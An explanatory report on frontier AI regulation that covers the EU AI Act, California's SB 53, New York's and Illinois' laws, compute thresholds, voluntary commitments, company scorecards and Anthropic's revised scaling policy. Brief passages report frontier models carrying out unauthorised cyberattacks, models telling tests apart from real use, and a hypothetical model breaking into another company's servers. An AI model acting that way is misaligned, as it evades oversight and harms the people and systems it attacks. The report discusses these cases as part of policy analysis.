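# Regulation of frontier AI developers: the instruments, the national regimes and the evidence on their effects

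## What frontier AI regulation is, and what it would mean for it to work

Frontier AI regulation is a new body of law and government policy that applies to companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of these models were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn company practices into legal duties. By December 2026 the European Union and California had such duties in force, New York and Illinois had passed laws that start in January 2027, and members of the US Congress were drafting federal ones. Most of these duties require a company to write something down and show it to somebody. Whether that makes AI safer is a separate and much harder question.

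### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad body of data and can then do many unrelated tasks, such as writing software or summarising a contract. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gave examples as of March 2025 that included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Because the frontier keeps moving, it is hard to define in a statute, so most laws use training compute as a proxy. This is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act has its own category, the "general-purpose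 AI model with systemic risk". It presumes that any model above 10^25 operations belongs in this category, and the European Commission can designate others.

Frontier developers are the few companies that train frontier models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the six chief executives who signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump in September 2026. Five run developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the sixth runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Chinese companies in the field include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. The three US state laws put heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, meaning those with high revenue.

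Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model. A company deploys a model when it lets outsiders use it. It can also use the model itself, which is called internal deployment, sometimes months before release or without ever releasing it. Internal deployment matters more than it once did because frontier models now write code at the companies that built them. A law that applied only after a model's release would not cover internal use of unreleased models.

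### The harms the laws address

Frontier laws leave most of what people complain about in AI to other law. Their subject is a small class of very large harms. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has the definition that the other two states copied. In the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

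- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. It also leaves out lost jobs, fake intimate images and fraud with cloned voices, however common these become. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It starts from much the same list and adds harmful manipulation.

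Evidence for the three dangers varies in strength. For weapons, it mostly shows so far that the danger cannot be excluded. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices building biological weapons. This falls short of showing that a novice could succeed. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, since companies have found criminals and state-linked groups using their tools in live operations, though the companies are the source of these reports. On loss of control, AP reported in December 2026 that frontier models had "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks". Such conduct fits the second or third item on the list, but the statute sets a far higher bar than a break-in, requiring a foreseeable path to fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

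Legislators therefore act on forecasts as much as on experience. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but if it waits for proof, that proof may be a disaster. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

### Six families of instruments

The tools that governments use, or are considering, fall into six families.

- A *voluntary commitment* is a promise that a company makes without any legal duty to make it.
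- A *disclosure duty* obliges a company to publish information about its models and how it manages their risks.
- A *reporting duty* obliges a company to inform a government body, often in confidence, of particular events or assessments.
- An *audit* is an outside check of whether a company does what the law or its own rules require.
- *Approval before release* means that a company may not put a model on the market until an authority has agreed.
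- *Liability* makes a company pay for harm that its model has caused.

The disclosure duties commonly involve two kinds of document, safety frameworks and model reports. A safety framework is a company's plan for which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. A model report accompanies a particular model and describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Companies usually call it a system card, but the term in the state laws is "transparency report". Reporting duties mainly cover critical safety incidents, as defined in SB 53, which developers must report to the state.

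People often confuse an audit with an independent evaluation, in which an outside body tests the model itself. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, the Illinois law, as requiring "safety audits of frontier AI models", but the text is narrower. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and model reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. A developer that followed its framework could therefore pass the audit even if its model was dangerous.

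Real laws combine different types of instrument. SB 315, for example, includes disclosure, reporting and audit requirements. None of the three state laws requires a developer to get approval before deploying a model, and the developer may publish its model report at the same time as it deploys. The New York and Illinois laws do not let a private person sue over a breach, so a victim would have to rely on general law.

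SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which makes the framework binding once it exists. But the developer sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards, so how much the law requires of a company depends a good deal on what that company chose to write.

### The regimes in December 2026

| Regime | Legal status | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models) | Binding law | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
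| California, SB 53 | Binding law | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| US federal measures | Voluntary accord; no frontier AI statute | September 2026 |
| China | Binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public | 15 August 2023 |
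| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute; voluntary testing with a government institute | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Binding law | 22 January 2026 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Framework law without penalties | 4 June 2025; in full from 1 September 2025 |

A single start date can mislead because parts of a law may take effect at different times. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission, whose AI Office supervises the providers, could enforce them with fines. For the Illinois law, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. A large developer needs a disclosure statement on file with the state from that day, but the safety framework requirement and the first audits come a year later.

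A law can also take effect months after it is signed. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months before it took effect, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), giving companies nine months to prepare.

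US federal regulation is the least settled. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes two opposing efforts. An executive order of December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, while the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026 that has not become law, would regulate frontier developers nationally. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December one of the bill's two sponsors was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

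### Four steps from text to outcome

Showing that one of these laws works takes four steps, and people who argue about AI law often stop at the second.

1. The text: the law is in force, covers the companies that matter and requires something definite of them.
2. The documents: the companies publish the frameworks and reports, and file what they must file.
3. The behaviour: the companies test, secure, delay or restrict their models differently because of the law.
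4. The harms: fewer catastrophes follow, or smaller ones.

A hypothetical case shows how the first two can succeed and the third fail. At a developer called Marram, four people have always spent two weeks testing whether each new model helps with biological weapons. A filter blocks the worst requests, and the sales department picks the release date. Then a law much like SB 53 comes into force, with penalties, and it plainly covers Marram. Marram's lawyers write a sixty-page framework that describes the two weeks, the four people and the filter. They set the threshold at which Marram would delay a release above anything the company expects to build for years. On launch day Marram publishes an accurate model report, and every three months it sends the state a summary of its internal risks.

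By the end of the year, Marram has gone from having no documents to having six. All of them are truthful and on time, and an attorney general would find nothing to prosecute. But Marram still tests for only two weeks with four people, and the sales department still chooses the release date.

One can fairly object to calling this a failure, because the California legislature declared that it intended to create more transparency, and outsiders do learn something new from Marram's documents. A rival's engineer or a legislator might spot that two weeks is too short, and the legislator could then write a stricter law. Bommasani and colleagues argue for this sort of policy, which first produces evidence for better policy later. Their argument is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves the third step to other people, who have to read the documents and act on them. Whether anybody did is again a factual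 question.

### The counterfactual and the confounder

Saying that Marram changed "because of the law" means that it acted differently from how it would have acted if the law had not passed and everything else had been the same. What it would have done is the counterfactual, and the difference between that and what it did is the law's effect. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from companies or periods that the law did not affect.

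There is some evidence of what companies would have done about safety frameworks without SB 53. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, before the law took effect. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The number of frameworks in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of SB 53's effect. Changes at companies that had published nothing, or whose reports had been thin, would be better evidence.

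A before-and-after comparison can also understate a law's effect. Suppose pressure from a competitor would have led Marram to cut its testing from two weeks to three days, but the law stopped it by prohibiting developers from ignoring their own frameworks. An observer would see two weeks of testing both before and after the law and conclude that nothing had changed, even though the law preserved eleven days of testing.

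A confounder is another cause that affects behaviour at the same time as the law, so that its effect looks like the law's. Suppose Marram doubles its testing to four weeks in the law's first spring, but a Marram model had broken into another company's servers that winter, and Marram's largest customer had threatened to leave. Those events could also have led Marram to test more, so the law may have caused half of the increase or none of it.

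The effects of California's SB 53 in 2026, its first year in force, are hard to isolate because other events could also have changed how developers behaved. Frontier models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, industry leaders warned in public about their own products, and six companies signed an accord that includes internal and external auditors. Companies also had good reason to prepare early for forthcoming laws in New York and Illinois. Comparing regulated companies with unregulated ones will not easily solve this problem, because so few large American developers escape the rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together set a de facto national standard, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) expects many developers to follow the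 strictest common rule wherever their customers are. If that is right, the laws' wider reach will make their effects harder to measure.

The fourth step is harder still. A company may change what it does without reducing harm, for instance by running more tests that miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Catastrophes on the statutory scale are also so rare that their absence is only weak evidence that a law works. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of one is 2% without a law and 1% with it. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 98% without the law and 99% with it. Over a decade, the chances are 82% and 90%, so ten years without a catastrophe would barely help to distinguish a law that halved the risk from one that did nothing. For the foreseeable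 future, nearly all the usable evidence about these laws will have to come from the third step.

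## Which models and developers the laws cover

A company planning a large training run needs to know beforehand whether the frontier laws will apply to the resulting model. The EU and the US states set compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. They also differ in what they count as training and in who is responsible for a model that someone else has modified.

### The legal tests

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training uses more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, though they do not bind companies. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold.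 This duty can arise before training begins, because companies allocate the compute in advance. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Good safeguards are not grounds for an exception, because the Commission treats them as a way to meet the duties.

The Commission can designate a model below that line only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. California has no such power. Under its SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces high compute thresholds like this one to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers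 must publish a safety framework. Other frontier developers must produce a short model report and report critical safety incidents.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and covered some models below the compute threshold. Legislators changed both provisions to address opponents' concerns. As a result, a start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales could train a model above 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework.

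Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that the December 2025 version of New York's law uses the same two thresholds. The New York law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research by universities. South Korea's AI Basic Act also ties its safety duties to training compute, and the government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. China's rules depend on the type of service. They cover generative AI that companies offer to the public in mainland China, regardless of training compute, and exclude models that are not available to the public.

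### Counting the operations

For most large language models, a short formula gives a fair estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two used to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change.

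Meta's Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. This figure is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. To bring a model of this size under SB 53, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

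A company can also estimate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method if the company believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was just above 10^25.

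The harder problem is deciding which operations belong in the total.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private | Counts, even for data the company discards | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | Does not count | Not mentioned |
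| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Compute used for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores) counts toward the thresholds. A model can therefore start below a threshold and cross it months after its original training run, so EU providers must keep counting compute for as long as they develop the model. Neither law counts the compute a model uses once it is running, although a model that reasons for longer often does better on hard problems.

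### Who answers for a modified model

Many companies train another developer's model a little further. Under the EU guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of this is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or another 5.2 trillion tokens. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. A company that exceeds the threshold for a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties itself.

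The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this test. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson defended the lenient approach, saying that a small modification should not burden a business with all the obligations. This makes sense for a bank that adapts a model to answer customers' questions, but less so for someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals, which takes a tiny fraction of the original compute and may make the model much more dangerous. The one-third rule is only an indication. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the Commission will judge case by case whether a modification is significant, so it could still pursue such a person if it could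 find them.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", according to the statute text at AGORA. On the natural reading, only a company's own compute counts, so fine-tuning another company's frontier model would not make it a frontier developer. A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the definition of a frontier model adds the compute used in later modifications to that of the original training run. On the natural reading, the original developer must report on substantially modified versions that it deploys itself, but nobody has to report on versions made by unrelated parties.

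### Hard cases

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability with relatively little compute. If a company has a 405-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them, writing the text takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, at two per parameter per token, and training the small model takes about 5 × 10^22. The total is roughly a twelfth of the EU's compute threshold and under 1% of California's. In the EU, however, the Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and mentions distillation as a technique that makes the boundary between models less clear. A small model that a company distils from its own large model might therefore inherit the large one's status, whereas a rival's distilled copy would not.

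Better training methods cause a similar problem. Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 2 × 10^26 operations and this year's more capable model with 8 × 10^25. Both are above the EU's threshold. In California, only the older, weaker model is a frontier model, unless the developer built the new one on the old one's weights, since then the earlier compute counts too. The company remains a frontier developer, but it does not have to produce a model report for its best model. If a capable model needed less than 10^25 operations, its provider would have no duty to notify the Commission, so even the EU would depend on the Commission noticing the model. California's legislature wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

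An open-weight model from abroad falls under the AI Act as soon as its developer offers it for download in the EU. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they have systemic risk, and a foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU. A developer can avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product for sale in the EU, that company becomes the provider instead. SB 53 has no territorial limit on who counts as a developer, as Gluck notes, so on paper it reaches a Chinese laboratory that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. However, a penalty would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets.

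The laws differ more on internal deployment. SB 53 defines frontier models by their training, so an unreleased model counts once its training passes 10^26 operations. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using such models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. But it does not have to publish a report on a model until it deploys the model, and giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

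The AI Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and its definition excludes models used for research and development before that point. The Commission still counts internal use as placing on the market if it is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that screens a company's European customers would qualify. The case is less clear for a model that writes most of the code for the company's next model, since one could argue that it is essential to a future product or that it is still research.

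### How many models are above the lines

Outsiders cannot count these models precisely, because developers of proprietary models do not publish exact compute figures. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. California's threshold of 10^26 operations leaves out some well-known companies. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use third-party estimates to place France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below it.

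If developers were keeping models below the compute threshold to avoid legal duties, an unusual number of models would probably fall just under it. Outside estimates are too rough to tell 0.9 × 10^26 from 1.1 × 10^26, so they could not reliably show such a cluster. Mistral is below the threshold, but a smaller budget would explain that as well as a wish to avoid the duties would.

### Compute, capability or company

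SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether a company can apply a test before training, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, which a developer knows roughly before training starts. It does worse on verification, for the same reason that the models are hard to count. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but still considers it the most suitable basis for a threshold at present.

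The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that compute becomes a less reliable measure of danger over time. An efficient model below the threshold can be more dangerous than a wasteful one just above it, as *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out. Computing is also getting cheaper, and the law firm Orrick expects more developers to cross a fixed threshold over time (*California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). A fixed threshold therefore covers models well behind the frontier and misses efficient ones near it. Raising it fixes the first problem but worsens the second.

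Officials have been slow to adjust the number, although their ability to do so is the usual reply to this criticism. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new Act. An internal note made reviewing it a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi found two months later that the Commission had not committed to a change, despite requests from experts and EU governments. In California, the department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would then have to act on them. An earlier draft of the state's law would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. New York gave its regulators power to make rules.

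A capability test would measure directly what a model can do. It suits a model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose skill at finding security flaws seems to come from a general ability to understand software, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. But nobody can measure a capability before the model exists, and a developer that hopes to stay outside a law has a reason to test half-heartedly. Bengio and colleagues also warned that some models distinguish tests from real use. The EU deals with these problems by keeping compute as the usual test and letting officials designate exceptions. That is a good design if officials use it, but the same internal note gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria.

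The third option is to regulate the company. SB 53 does this only in part, because a company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. A pure company test would cover any developer above a certain size, including its distilled, efficient and unreleased models. Such a test suits duties like protecting model weights or supervising internal use, which concern how a company runs rather than any single model. Revenue is also easier to check than compute, at least for companies that publish accounts.

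A revenue threshold would miss a start-up with billions in funding and no sales. Legislators could instead use spending on AI research and computing, which a serious frontier developer could hardly avoid. They would then have to decide what duties the company has for its many harmless models. If those duties depend on each model's risk, the law again needs a test for individual models. A company test therefore works better for security and internal oversight than for deciding which models need a public report.

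## Voluntary commitments and how far companies have kept them

In July 2023, the leading American AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models, secure the model weights and publish what they found. The promises were not legally enforceable, and the European Commission could not fine a developer under the AI Act until three years later. The companies' record since then is the closest evidence available of how developers would behave without the later laws, when they risk only their reputation. The comparison is imperfect because a company that expects regulation may behave better than one that expects none.

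### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They undertook to:

- look for dangerous behaviour in their models before release, using both staff and outsiders (known as red-teaming);
- share information about risks with governments and with each other;
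- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them;
- publish each model's capabilities and limitations;
- research the risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

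The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. The signatories included Mistral, Zhipu of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung of South Korea. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

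In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about how their models work. The White House Accord of September 2026, which six American chief executives signed with President Trump, is also voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is too recent for anyone to have scored how well the signatories have kept it.

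### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they worded from the text of the eight commitments. A company got a point for an indicator only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

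The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, had the lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored highest on commitments that required little of them. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Scores on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images averaged 92%, but half the companies make no models that generate either, and most of those companies got the points automatically. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every kind of risk listed in the commitments.

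Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (A table in the same paper gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%.) The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, though it may still have done so. The companies never promised to publish proof of what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a company that guards its weights well has good reasons not to disclose how. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three points for weight security, so the need for secrecy does not explain all the zeros.

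Points can also be misleading. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment to "protect children" is so vague that the researchers could hardly have refused Meta the point. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

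The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies with high scores are mostly ones that would have done what they promised anyway.

### Grading the safety frameworks

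Twelve companies published the safety framework they had promised under the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of the published frameworks also lacked capability thresholds, which are the most important part. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR, counts 11 policies that cover the security of model weights but only nine that set capability thresholds.

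Stelling and her colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They graded the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is in charge. Each framework could score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider".

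Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could check. Most had no executive responsible for risk, and seven did not mention internal audit. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

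Nuclear power had decades to develop these practices, while AI companies have had about three years. The paper acknowledges this and describes its benchmark as aspirational. But by its calculation, a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without devising new practices.

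That calculation assumes that if one company can make a promise, another can too. For 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers has the highest score. A company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on its promises. G42, for instance, came third with 24%. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, as the authors disclose.

The grades apply only to the documents, and don't measure how carefully a company works or whether it follows its framework. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model report, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. xAI had also set capability thresholds in a draft framework, but removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

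### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index*, in which seven experts graded nine companies. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, covering documents as well as practices such as testing and whistleblower protection. The experts saw evidence collected up to 3 June and graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The overall grade is the average across the areas.

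Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None got more than a D+ in that area.

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a C in a later edition, but its underlying score only moved from 2.31 to 2.28. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, a drop large enough to take seriously, though the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, between the editions.

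Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the institute could not verify their claims. Two indicators measure cooperation or opinion more than safety. One gives credit for answering the survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Its models are open-weight, which may excuse a low score for monitoring users but does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework two years after promising one in Seoul.

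### Where the graders agree

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety practice (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

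All three assessments ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest and showed large differences between companies. They also concluded that outsiders have too little information to judge the companies. Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence for nearly half of the points they checked, and the other two assessments found vague thresholds and little independent oversight.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI. On that subject the two are close to a single source. All three also rely heavily on what companies publish, which favours companies that write a lot. When they differ, it is usually because they measured different things. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on frameworks because its framework contains firmer promises, but it scores lower once graders count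 research and testing.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, the company released a third version that no longer contained this promise.

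Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, set out the company's reasons for changing its policy. The main one is a collective action problem, in which the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a new level, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

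The promise had been weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. If two developers both adopt this clause and approach a threshold unprepared, each can cite the other as its reason to go ahead, and neither breaks its promise. A promise with such a clause restrains a company only while it is ahead of its competitors or they are equally careful.

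Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against helping people make biological weapons, but stopped promising some that it had not yet built. The most important of these was security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the model weights, which Anthropic now recommends for the whole industry. It will adopt such measures if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In place of the old promises, it publishes non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally.

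Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal that the danger was serious, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying deployment will not have the same effect. They warn that other companies might drop their own promises without adding any new reports. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Finally, they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that its reports get outside review only in narrow circumstances.

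They nevertheless came to view the change more positively, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. This is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it implies that the company was unlikely to keep its earlier promise to pause. For more than two years, outsiders had treated that promise as the strongest part of the best framework in the industry.

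By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Before Anthropic retreated, Google DeepMind had already revised its framework so that it could justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for that change, whereas Anthropic explained its own at length.

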